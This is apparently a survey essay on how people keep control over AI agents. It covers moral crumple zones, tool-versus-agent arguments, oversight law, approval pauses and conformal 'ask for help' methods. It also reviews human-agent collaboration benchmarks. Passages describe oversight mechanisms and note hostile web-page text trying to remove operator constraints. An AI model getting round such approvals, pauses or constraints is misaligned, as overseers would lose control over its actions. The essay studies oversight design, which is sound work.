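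Neither condition requires a person to decide on each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can exercise control from a distance and in advance, so they reject the view of some critics of autonomous weapons that a human operator must initiate every attack. They doubt, however, that existing military procedures would ensure that commanders understand the weapons well enough. They also argue that being in the loop isn't sufficient for control, since the person may lack the information or the options to influence what happens. A customer who says "return Monday's kettle, the other box is open" and then leaves has more control than one who stays to approve an order number they don't recognize.

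*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what can happen to people who are formally responsible for an automated system but have limited control over it. Such a person can become a *moral crumple zone*, absorbing the blame when the system fails as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

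One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

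Soon after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. A preliminary investigation later found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was off while Uber's software was driving.

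Operators don't always get the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its screen showed that no dose had been delivered when one had, so technicians could not have known about the fault. Investigators had also spent months on the causes before the press reported the accidents, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. An agent's user may be in a weaker position than those technicians, because a long trace and a log of approvals make it look as though the user could have caught the mistake, even if nobody could realistically have read it all in time.

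Elish's study of public perceptions of blame in a few famous accidents shows that a person can be blamed for something they barely controlled, though not how often this happens or how courts would rule. The argument from responsibility therefore supports human decisions only when the person has the facts, time and authority to decide differently. If an employer can't provide these, asking an employee for approval mostly determines who will be blamed.

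### Many small delegations

People delegate small choices to save time, and each delegation may be reasonable, but early choices limit later ones. Suppose someone asks an agent to find them a flat. The agent decides which websites to search, which listings to discard and which landlords to contact first. The user makes the final choice, but only between two flats out of 300, and they never saw the criteria that ruled out the rest. They have lost most of their control over the outcome without agreeing to give it up.

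*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how control passes from people to the system in stages. In a simple tool call, people determine which function runs, and the model determines how. In a multi-step agent, people determine only which functions exist, and the model chooses which to run, when and how. At the highest level, the model writes and executes new code. In these terms, selection returns one of the multi-step agent's choices, which function to run, to the user.

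Mitchell and colleagues reviewed product descriptions and research on agents and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They conclude that the risks grow as users give up more control, partly because steps that seem safe one at a time can combine to cause harm. They also conclude that some benefits grow, such as the help an agent can give. These are reasoned judgments, since Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

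Mitchell and colleagues oppose developing agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and they prefer semi-autonomous systems. Programming agents already write and run code, so whether this objection covers them depends on how tight the constraints have to be. Mitchell and colleagues also call for reliable overrides, clear boundaries and the ability to say "no", which is much less than requiring a person to decide every action.

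Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems, but someone who approves an agent's action from the agent's own summary may have nothing to compare it with.

A gradual transfer of control isn't necessarily bad. If a company measures an agent's errors for six months and then stops reviewing its routine bookings, it has chosen the transfer and has grounds for it. The argument against gradual transfer works only if people are also likely to miss the overall change or be unable to reverse it. Reversing it would be harder if they had lost the skill to do the work themselves.

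Having the user approve every small action may not solve the problem either. Someone who approves 60 steps in a search for a flat could still fail to notice how far the search had narrowed. They might learn more by looking once at the discarded listings. Users most need to keep control of the decisions that rule out many later options, such as the maximum rent or the neighborhood.

### Tools that turn into agents

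One proposal would let people keep every decision by building AI that only gives advice. Karnofsky (2012), then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the relevant passage, distinguishes a tool from an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool presents the result to a person, while an agent carries the action out. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

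Karnofsky argued that nearly all software keeps the calculation separate from the execution, so developers can leave the execution out. He expected advanced AI to work this way by default, and thought such "tool AI" could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. Selection preserves part of this idea, although the software carries out whatever the person picks. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* summarizes the reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, who argued that tool AI would not be trivial to build and that it isn't obvious developers should or will build general AI this way.

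The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. People would rather be driven to their destination than be given advice on a route. Having a person in the process also limits its speed. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process doesn't reduce the time taken by the other parts. If an overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

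If an agent works for 10 minutes and waits another 10 while a person answers 30 questions at 20 seconds each, making the model ten times faster only cuts the task from 20 minutes to 11. With the faster model and only three questions, the task would take two minutes. Zou and colleagues answer the objection about delay by having the agent do many subtasks alone and involve people only at critical points. That reduces the delay, but people give up most of the decisions.

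Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data, searches and experiments can learn more than one that must use whatever it receives. An agent can also do anything a tool can, since it can choose not to act. The argument is stronger against pure tools than against selection, where the model can search and read freely and the person chooses only the actions with serious consequences.

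Advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers, offers a precedent for having a person select from a machine's suggestions. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. According to Gwern, human players later contributed a great deal by picking among several moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, as the programs improved, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games. People now help mainly by preparing openings.

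This is good evidence that the accuracy gained from human selection can disappear, but it is less relevant to the other reasons for keeping the decision with a person. A chess player knows from the start that they want to win, and a bad move harms nobody outside the game. Someone choosing a flat may still be working out what they want, and someone approving a dismissal has to answer to the person who loses their job.

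Product history so far supports Gwern's economic prediction. Companies first offered LLMs to the public mainly as chatbots that answered questions, then gave them tools and let them act. Claude Code goes a step further by having a classifier review actions by default. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the change. But a tool can also become an agent in practice without any change to the software, because people check its answers less as they come to trust it, as when a driver always follows the route a navigation app suggests.

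### How oversight can protect a bad system

Green objects that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, such as algorithms that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasized human discretion and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. In each case, the human role helps make using the algorithm acceptable.

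Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers. If so, the policies leave the danger in place while making officials and the public more willing to accept the algorithm. They also shift the blame when something goes wrong from the leaders who bought the system to the staff who operate it.

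Green illustrates the problem with *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about using a risk score in sentencing. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores if they kept their discretion, and upheld the sentence because it would have been the same without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be good enough for that purpose. Green thinks a court that wouldn't accept an algorithm without human oversight has little reason to accept it with oversight that doesn't work.

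Green's evidence mostly concerns predictions about other people, where the official often knows less than the algorithm's designers hoped. The objection is weaker for a customer choosing their own refund, who knows something the agent doesn't and has a direct interest in the result. It applies more closely to an employee who approves an agent's decisions about strangers all day. Green also mentions that staff at a child welfare agency overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and that people can do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing an algorithm's suggestion.

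Green doesn't want to leave decisions to machines instead. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm. For an agent, this would mean measuring how often reviewers catch bad actions, and only then relying on their approval as a safeguard.

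### What laws and codes require

Few rules that mention human control require a person to choose the next action. A Canadian directive, one of the policies Green covers, comes close by requiring a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. But it doesn't ensure that the official sees any alternatives, so approving a single recommendation could be enough to comply.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and decide not to use the system. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The article doesn't generally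 require anyone to approve an action before it happens.

Article 14 also names automation bias. It requires a design that lets overseers "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, particularly when the system makes recommendations for human decisions. That would cover many selection menus. But the article sets no minimum catch rate, and Green reports that even training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

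The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. It requires a form of per-action approval in which at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although it allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The EU published the regulation on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law firm VdA gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those in products.

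In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework recommends that organizations define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve what the agent does, such as before an irreversible action. This is per-action approval for selected actions. The framework also warns that people may trust an agent too much once it has a good record.

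Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct covers how the company's own models should behave. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These provisions protect people's ability to stop a model and set limits on it, but they don't by themselves let users choose its next action. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published in September 2026, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

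## System tests: offering options, pausing and taking instructions

The right to stop or redirect an agent is of little use unless the software gives people a chance to exercise it. The software has to generate options worth choosing from, pause the agent while someone decides, and make sure the agent still follows the decision many steps later. Researchers have built and tested systems that do these things, though mostly on benchmarks and with few real users.

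### How a robot decides when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with an LLM. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. KnowNo handles such cases as follows:

1. The LLM reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next actions, A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
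2. The software gives the five options back to the LLM as a multiple-choice question and records the probability the model assigns to each letter. It uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.
3. The software drops every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot shows them to a person, who chooses.

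An LLM's probabilities can be badly wrong, so KnowNo doesn't take them at face value. It sets the threshold by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a model's record on past examples to work out how long a list has to be. The designer picks an acceptable failure rate, ε, and collects N example tasks with known answers. Each example gets a score:

score = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the right action)

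A high score means the model thought the right action was unlikely. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If that score is q, the list keeps every option with

probability ≥ 1 − q.

Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. With ε = 0.15, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Suppose the 341st score is 0.75, so that an option needs a probability of at least 0.25 to stay on the list. The kettle assistant might then produce this:

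| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Request a refund for Tuesday's order | 0.52 | Yes |
| B. Request a refund for Monday's order | 0.31 | Yes |
| C. Ask the shop about its returns policy | 0.09 | No |
| D. Search the mail again | 0.05 | No |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.03 | No |

The assistant asks the customer to choose between A and B, and the customer, who knows which box is open, picks B. If the model had given A 0.80 and B 0.12, only A would have remained as an option, and the assistant would have sent the wrong request without asking.

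The method limits how often this can happen. If a new task comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%, and in those cases the right action is on the list. This holds however poor the model's probabilities are, because a worse model gets a lower threshold and so longer lists. KnowNo also tightens the threshold slightly in case the examples are unrepresentative. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the system still met its 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%.

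For a task with several steps, the software scores each example by the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

This removes one weakness of Horvitz's thresholds, which are only as reliable as the agent's probabilities. But KnowNo doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts as one failure, the same as putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl. The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so the 15% of tasks that fail could all be the kind where errors do the most damage.

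The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The person must choose the right option whenever it is on the list, and must stop the robot when it isn't. If the right action is on the list in 85% of tasks, the robot asks in 60% of them, and the person picks wrongly one time in ten, the success rate drops to about 80%. New tasks must resemble the calibration examples, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop. The text given to the model must describe the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action.

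In a test with a real robot arm that sorted toy food, KnowNo succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, against a target success rate of 75%. A robot that never asked for help succeeded in 38%. But KnowNo needed help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, and Ren and colleagues assumed that the answers were always right. These results are from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would need to ask.

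Later researchers mainly tried to make the robot ask less. *Introspective Planning* (2024) found that KnowNo kept its high success rate but asked many unnecessary questions. The paper's method guides the model to reason about what is uncertain or unsafe and then list the plausible options directly, which led to far fewer unnecessary questions. However, options listed directly don't come with KnowNo's guarantee.

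In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) kept the guarantee and retrained the model instead. Their training adds a penalty when the list contains both the right action and a rival. The penalty is roughly the strongest rival's score minus the threshold. If B is right in the kettle example, the rival is A and the penalty is 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27. In tests on robot planning tasks, this method produced shorter lists and fewer requests for help than other ways of fine-tuning.

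All three papers aim to minimize how often the system asks the person a question. That makes sense if the person is only there to correct the robot, but someone who wants to choose their own hotel gets no say once the model predicts with high confidence which one they will like. Researchers have separately used a wildfire game to test whether people choose better from a narrowed list.

### Holding an action until someone decides

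KnowNo's robot stands still until it gets an answer. An agent that handles someone's mail may have to wait overnight. In that time its server might restart and a shop might change its returns policy, so pausing the agent takes more software than a button for the person's reply.

The harness has to catch the model's request before it runs. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to decide which requests to hold. Magentic-UI is an open-source research system from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and edits files. Its developers label each type of action as never, maybe or always irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so it runs at once. Uploading a file always is, so the program always pauses for the user's approval. Clicking a button might be, so a second LLM decides for each click whether to ask the user.

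The harness then has to save the record of the task so far, the pending request with all its arguments, and the agent's place in the plan. Magentic-UI keeps the conversation in a database and periodically saves the internal state of its agents, so a user can close a session and pick it up later. Circumstances can change while the agent is paused. If the shop's deadline for returns passes overnight, a pending refund request may fail in the morning, so the harness should check such facts again before it goes ahead.

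The system should show the person a description taken from the saved request. A summary written by the model is easier to read, but it can repeat the model's mistake. For example, "Return the duplicate kettle" sounds right to the customer, but seeing "send request, order placed Tuesday" lets them object if that is the wrong order. When the person chooses among options, each option needs its own complete request, including the arguments.

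When the person approves a request, the harness should run the saved copy exactly as the person saw it. If it only passes the approval to the model, the model will generate the request again, possibly with different arguments. If the person edits an argument, the edited request replaces the saved one. The harness also has to mark the request as used, or a second click could send a second refund.

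Systems also differ in what they do when the user doesn't respond. Claude Code, as described earlier, doesn't run an action that nobody has approved. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a browser extension, has the opposite default. It highlights the part of the page it is about to use and explains why, then goes ahead if the user doesn't object within five seconds. The user can also pause it, take over for a few steps and hand control back. This spares people from approving every click. Five seconds is enough to notice that the agent is opening the "Customers" tab when it should open "Orders", but not to check something away from the screen, such as a box in the kitchen.

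A pause can also offer the user too few choices. Magentic-UI's approval prompt accepts only yes or no, and 4 of the 12 participants in a user study wanted a third option to change the plan at that point. Six participants thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval.

### Pauses the model asks for

In the designs above, a program can stop the agent whether or not the model would have stopped on its own. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide when to involve the user, whom the system presents as a tool the agent can call. A questionnaire records the user's skills, knowledge and authority to make decisions, and the system includes the answers in the model's prompt. The model then divides the task into parts and calls on the user when a part needs human judgment, private information or permission.

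Tang and colleagues tested this with 32 people, half of them planning trips and half outlining stories. Each person spent 15 minutes with Human Tool and 15 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant that had the same model and task tools. The travel plans scored 87% for accuracy with Human Tool and 73% with chat. Human raters preferred the Human Tool stories more often. Mental effort was about a fifth lower with Human Tool in story writing, but the difference in travel planning could have been chance.

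So having a model ask for input when it needs it can work well for people, at least for a quarter of an hour. But the system also guided users through the task step by step, and participants gave that guidance much of the credit. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from asking at the right moments. Some participants felt "carried along", and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints to make the user's control more explicit.

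As in the kettle example, a model that detects no problem won't request help. Magentic-UI also lets its lead model decide when to hand a step to the user, but instructs it to try everything else first. In two tests with simulated users, the model requested help in 10% and 4% of tasks, yet about half or more of the tasks failed.

The difference matters most when an action needs permission. In the benchmark *HAS-BENCH*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (July 2026) included 35 tasks with an action that the agent must not take without authorization. They gave GPT-4.1 different ways to involve a simulated user. It avoided unauthorized actions in 51% of the tasks when it could only ask clarifying questions, in 54% when it could only get feedback on its work, and in 100% when the user could approve or veto actions. However, the score only measures whether somebody approved the action, so an agent whose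 user agreed to everything would also score 100%.

A programmed pause therefore suits payments, because it reliably stops the agent before every one, which a designer shouldn't count on the model to do. The model's own pauses suit questions about preferences that a program can't anticipate, such as whether a traveler cares about a balcony.

### Making a correction last

A person may want to decide later actions as well as the next one. The customer who chooses Monday's order also wants the assistant to leave Tuesday's order alone from then on. Most agents just add such an instruction to the record of the task. In the Magentic-UI study, three of the 12 participants were disappointed that the agent didn't take their changes to the plan into account.

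Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Authority Injection*, name two reasons why this happens. The model has to guess what a typed remark applies to and for how long, and the remark loses influence as more text piles up after it. In their system, published in October 2026, the operator fills in a form, and the software rejects it if a required field is missing. The software then places the instruction at the very top of every later prompt. There are three types:

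- A *constraint* sets a limit that the agent can't see in its own data, such as a robot's failing battery. It stays until the operator lifts it or the job it concerns is finished.
- A *priority* makes a task or a type of task more urgent, and it expires when the work is done.
- A *strategy* sets a way of working, such as keeping the robots in separate areas, for the whole mission or for a fixed number of planning rounds.

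If two instructions conflict, constraints override priorities, and priorities override strategies. Within a type, a newer instruction replaces an older one about the same robot or task. The planning model can read the instructions but has no tool for adding, changing or deleting them, so text on a hostile web page can't make it remove one.

In the refund example, a constraint against returning Tuesday's order would still be at the top of the prompt when the model fills in the order number. But the software guarantees only that the constraint is there, and the model could still ignore it. To make it binding, the harness would have to check each refund request against the constraint and block any that breaks it.

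Tran and colleagues tested the system with nine models in eight simulated robot scenarios. Adding the instructions raised a model's success rate in 18 of 71 comparisons, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in 40. In one scenario, a high-priority task sat in a sealed room that no robot could enter. Four models that had scored zero there reached 50% or 75% once a constraint ruled the task out. In another scenario, which required groups of robots to work in sequence, one model's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

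The test also compared these models with ones that received no correction. It shows what happens when a model gets extra information through this form, but not whether the form works better than a typed sentence. The software added the instructions before the first round of planning, so the test gives little evidence about whether a model would keep following a correction made halfway through a long task.

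When a user takes over in CowPilot, the software records their clicks and typing, and an LLM translates these into the same format as the agent's own actions. These actions then appear in the agent's history, so it is less likely to repeat or undo them. The record doesn't include the user's reasons, so the agent still has to infer them.

### Five systems and their results

The systems with published tests divide authority in different ways. In CowPilot, the agent acts unless the user objects. In Magentic-UI, the user edits and approves a plan, approves risky actions and can interrupt at any time.

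*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to selection. It is a document editor for researchers in which an agent proposes several plans for answering a question, and the user picks one. The user can then rewrite the plan's steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. When the agent reaches a step assigned to the user, it waits. The user can also correct a step's output, for example by removing irrelevant papers, before the next step uses it.

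*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets the person and the agent work without taking turns. Both can edit the same document and send messages at any time, without waiting for the other's permission. HAS-Bench lets researchers vary the person's role, from no involvement, through equal partnership, to a larger role than the agent's.

| System | Tasks and users | Result without and with the person | Person's share of steps |
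|---|---|---|---|
| CowPilot (Huq and colleagues) | 27 web tasks; three of the researchers | 48% and 95% success | 15% |
| Magentic-UI (Mozannar and colleagues) | 162 questions that need web searches, files or code; two simulated users | 30% alone; 43% or 52% with a user | Not reported |
| Cocoa (Feng and colleagues) | Open questions from the users' own projects; 16 researchers | No success rate; compared with a chat assistant | Not reported |
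| Collaborative Gym (Shao and colleagues) | Travel plans, data analysis, literature reviews; real users | Joint work beat the agent's own work in 86%, 74% and 66% of comparisons | Not reported |
| HAS-Bench (Wu and colleagues) | 397 tasks in six fields; simulated users | 19% and 36% success with GPT-4.1, averaged over the fields | 20% to 52%, depending on the field |

CowPilot is the only one of the five with a measured success rate for real people working alone. They completed 89% of the tasks, and person and agent together completed 95%. This is weak evidence of complementarity, because the difference amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks and the users had helped to build the system. With a much weaker model, person and agent together completed only 81%, fewer than the person alone, and the person had to take nearly half of the steps.

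The 15% figure also understates the person's work. The user performed about one of the 7.5 steps in a typical task, but still had to watch the rest and decide each time whether to object. Huq and colleagues found that users often stepped in when the agent was stuck in a loop or did something obviously wrong. A wrong order number in a form that otherwise looks correct is harder to notice.

Much of Magentic-UI's gain may have come from answers that the simulated user supplied. In the test that reached 52%, this user gave the final answer in 18% of tasks because the agent had given none. The user had a solution plan written by a person, which often contained the answer. If all of those answers were right, they would account for 18 of the 22 percentage points by which the success rate rose. Mozannar and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real users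 can step in at any time, but real users can also be wrong and rarely have the solution.

Participants gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer the agent, against 3 for a chat assistant built on the same model. They found the two about equally easy to use and equally useful. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. They spent 34% of the session just reading output, compared with 54% with the chat assistant. The extra control changed how people worked and how much control they felt they had, but Feng and colleagues found no sign that it gave participants better results.

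The comparisons in Collaborative Gym relied on users' judgments. That is reasonable for a travel plan, whose quality depends partly on the user's preferences, but people may also favor work they helped produce. Communication broke down in 65% of the sessions with real users. With simulated users, the basic collaborative agent built on GPT-4o finished 75% of its travel plans within the step limit, compared with 87% for the autonomous agent, though its completed plans scored slightly higher.

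HAS-Bench shows in the most detail when involvement helps. An equal partnership raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models. GPT-4.1 gained most in research tasks, where its success rate rose from 13% to 67%, but its success rate on airline bookings fell from 16% to 10%. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, gained nothing because it couldn't make use of the help. Wu and colleagues report the person's share of steps inconsistently, giving both 32% and 22% for GPT-4.1 on coding tasks.

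Wu and colleagues also tested a more active user, who gave information at a fixed point without waiting for a question. In coding and research, this setup solved 27 tasks that the equal partnership had failed, but failed 13 that the partnership had solved. They attributed the 13 failures to input that came too early or only distracted the agent.

The kind of input also mattered. When a task had hidden requirements, clarifying questions recovered 29% of the failures, compared with 17% for feedback on finished work. When several people's wishes had to fit together, feedback recovered 35% and clarifying questions 18%. In five of the six types of task, the best single kind of input outperformed all three combined.

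### Simulated users and real ones

A simulated user is an LLM instructed to behave like a person. Simulated users make large tests affordable and repeatable, and researchers can use them to check whether an agent asks sensible questions and uses the answers. These tests don't measure how closely a real person would read a request after already handling dozens that day.

The tests also tend to give the simulated user something valuable to say. In Collaborative Gym, the simulated user has information that the agent lacks, and Wu and colleagues adapted their tasks so that human participation would matter. This is a fair way to test whether an agent can collaborate, but it provides little evidence about ordinary work, where many requests for approval concern harmless actions and the user may know no more than the agent does.

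Changing the simulated user's persona can greatly change an agent's success rate. Wu and colleagues tested three personas in each field while keeping the tasks and the agent the same. GPT-4.1's success rate varied by 63 percentage points in bargaining, 33 in research and 22 in coding. Real people presumably differ at least as much, so an average result from one simulated user is a weak guide to how well the agent would do in a particular office. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 also played the user and judged the results, and it was the agent that gained most from the user's help. Wu and colleagues tried other simulated users on some of the tasks.

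None of these figures measures how often real people catch an agent's mistakes. Magentic-UI's simulated users raised the success rate, but a real user who approved every plan unread could have left it at 30%. In the small study with 12 real users, three accepted output even though they weren't sure that the agent had gone about the task correctly. One noticed that it had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial website but was "just gonna trust it". Another saw that it had found only five of six recipes and thought that was good enough. That may have been sensible, since a missing recipe does little harm, but a simple success rate doesn't distinguish such a choice from carelessness.

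The tests also used older models than current agents do. CowPilot, Cocoa and Human Tool used GPT-4o, and the models in HAS-Bench were all more than a year old when it came out. A reliable agent leaves less for a person to fix than one that fails half its tasks, so the gains in these tests can't be assumed to hold for current agents. The reasons for pausing before a payment don't depend on those gains.

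People also may not use the authority a system gives them. Before building Cocoa, Feng and colleagues interviewed nine doctoral students, who said they wanted to keep the higher-level reasoning for themselves. In the 90-minute lab study, most participants gave the agent every step, including those that Cocoa had reserved for them. Some were curious about what the agent could do, and one said there wasn't enough time to do the steps personally. Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. With more time and a better idea of the agent's limits, they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions and close reading.

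## Experiments in which people choose the next action

When people choose an agent's next action from a list, a short list protects them from bad choices but may leave out the action they want. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) looked for the best compromise using a game in which 1,600 people fought simulated wildfires. On each turn, an AI narrowed the possible moves and the player picked one of those left.

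### The ε rule

The AI gives every possible action a score. The software rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then offers the person every action with

score ≥ 1 − ε.

Here ε is a gap between scores, unlike the ε in KnowNo, which was an acceptable failure rate. With five possible actions, the lists might look like this:

| Action | Score | On the list at ε = 0.1? | On the list at ε = 0.3? |
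|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| D | 0.60 | No | No |
| E | 0.00 | No | No |

If ε is 0, only A stays on the list, so the AI in effect decides. If ε is 1, all five actions stay, and the person decides without help.

The full rule also adds a small random boost to every score except the highest. In the wildfire game, the boost averaged about 0.008. At ε = 0.1, action C gets onto the list only if its boost is at least 0.02, which happens about 5% of the time. As ε rises, C appears more often, so people's average results change gradually. Without the boost, C would not appear until ε reached 0.12, and people's results could jump at that point.

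Straitouri and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the probabilities of the possible lists can change as ε changes. The total change in these probabilities is at most 2√2 / (σ√π) times the change in ε, where σ sets the size of the boost. The game uses σ = 0.01, which makes the multiplier about 160, so moving ε by 0.001 shifts the probabilities by at most 0.16 in total. The limit is the same for any number of actions.

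### Searching for the best ε

Because nearby values of ε give similar results, a designer doesn't have to test them all. Straitouri and colleagues propose this search:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves.
2. Have people play a few games at the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75, and average their results.
3. Drop any interval whose average trails the best one by more than a set margin.
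4. Split the remaining intervals in half and repeat, with more games at each midpoint, until the budget of games runs out.

The margin is (2 + L/2) times the length of the interval, where L is a limit on how quickly average results can change with ε. The search is therefore cautious at first and becomes stricter as the intervals shrink. With the paper's settings, it uses 4 games per midpoint in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third.

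Straitouri and colleagues tested the search after the experiment, on results drawn from the recorded games. For the same number of games, it found a better value of ε than an even search over 100 values did. One example run used a budget of 30,000 games. A single customer is not going to request that many refunds, so the maker of an assistant would have to pool results from many users. The search also needs a score for each attempt. The wildfire game provides one, but someone's choice of hotel is harder to score.

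On average, the best ε can't do worse than the person alone or the AI alone, because those are the two ends of the range of candidates. The experiment could therefore only show whether a value in between does better than both.

### The wildfire game

The game shows a forest of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. On each turn, the player puts out the fire on one tile. The other fires then spread at random to neighboring tiles, more easily where the trees are dense, and a fire the player doesn't put out dies after three turns. Once nothing is burning, the player's score is the number of healthy tiles left. The AI was a small neural network that had learned the game from 150,000 simulated rounds. The software faded the burning tiles not on the AI's list, and players couldn't click on them.

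Each person played ten games, 16,000 in all, at values of ε that the software assigned at random. The AI alone did much better than unaided people, and people who chose from the AI's list did better still when ε was around 0.1. At the best value of ε, their average result was 29.65% above that of unaided people and 2.31% above that of the AI. The result is a count of tiles that catch fire, with later losses weighted slightly less, so these figures mean roughly 30% and 2% fewer tiles lost.

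This is complementarity, but the margin over the AI is narrow. The difference is statistically significant, and several other values of ε also beat the AI. However, the 2.31% result comes from the best of many values, chosen after the games were over, so part of it may be luck.

The larger gain, over unaided play, may come mostly from blocking bad moves. At ε = 0.1, a player who would have chosen action D or E has to choose A or B instead, and even a random pick between those two is a good move. People improve on the AI only if they are better than it at choosing between actions it scores almost equally. Straitouri and colleagues did not test how players made that choice.

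Players could choose among the options offered but couldn't change them. A player who saw a better move on a faded tile couldn't make it, and whenever the second-best action scored well below the best, only one tile was left to click. In the refund example, suppose the assistant scores the refund for Tuesday's order at 1 and the one for Monday's order at 0.7. At ε = 0.1, the customer can't choose Monday's, which is the right one. The wildfire players saw the same map as the AI, so they had no extra information like the open box in the kitchen. If people often know something important that the AI doesn't, the search should settle on a larger ε and leave them more options, but no experiment has yet tested this with the ε rule.

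The AI in the game was also not an LLM. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that a language model could provide the scores. But an LLM agent's possible actions are harder to list and score than burning tiles, because the arguments of each tool call can vary in countless ways. They acknowledge that one toy game may not predict results in real work, and recommend extending the method to account for safety before anyone uses it in high-stakes settings.

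### Six everyday tasks with an LLM agent

*Plan-Then-Execute* tested people's control over an LLM agent in an experiment with 248 participants. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Its six tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, were simulated and involved no real money. One group left everything to the agent. A second edited the agent's plan, a third controlled its actions as it carried out the plan, and a fourth did both.

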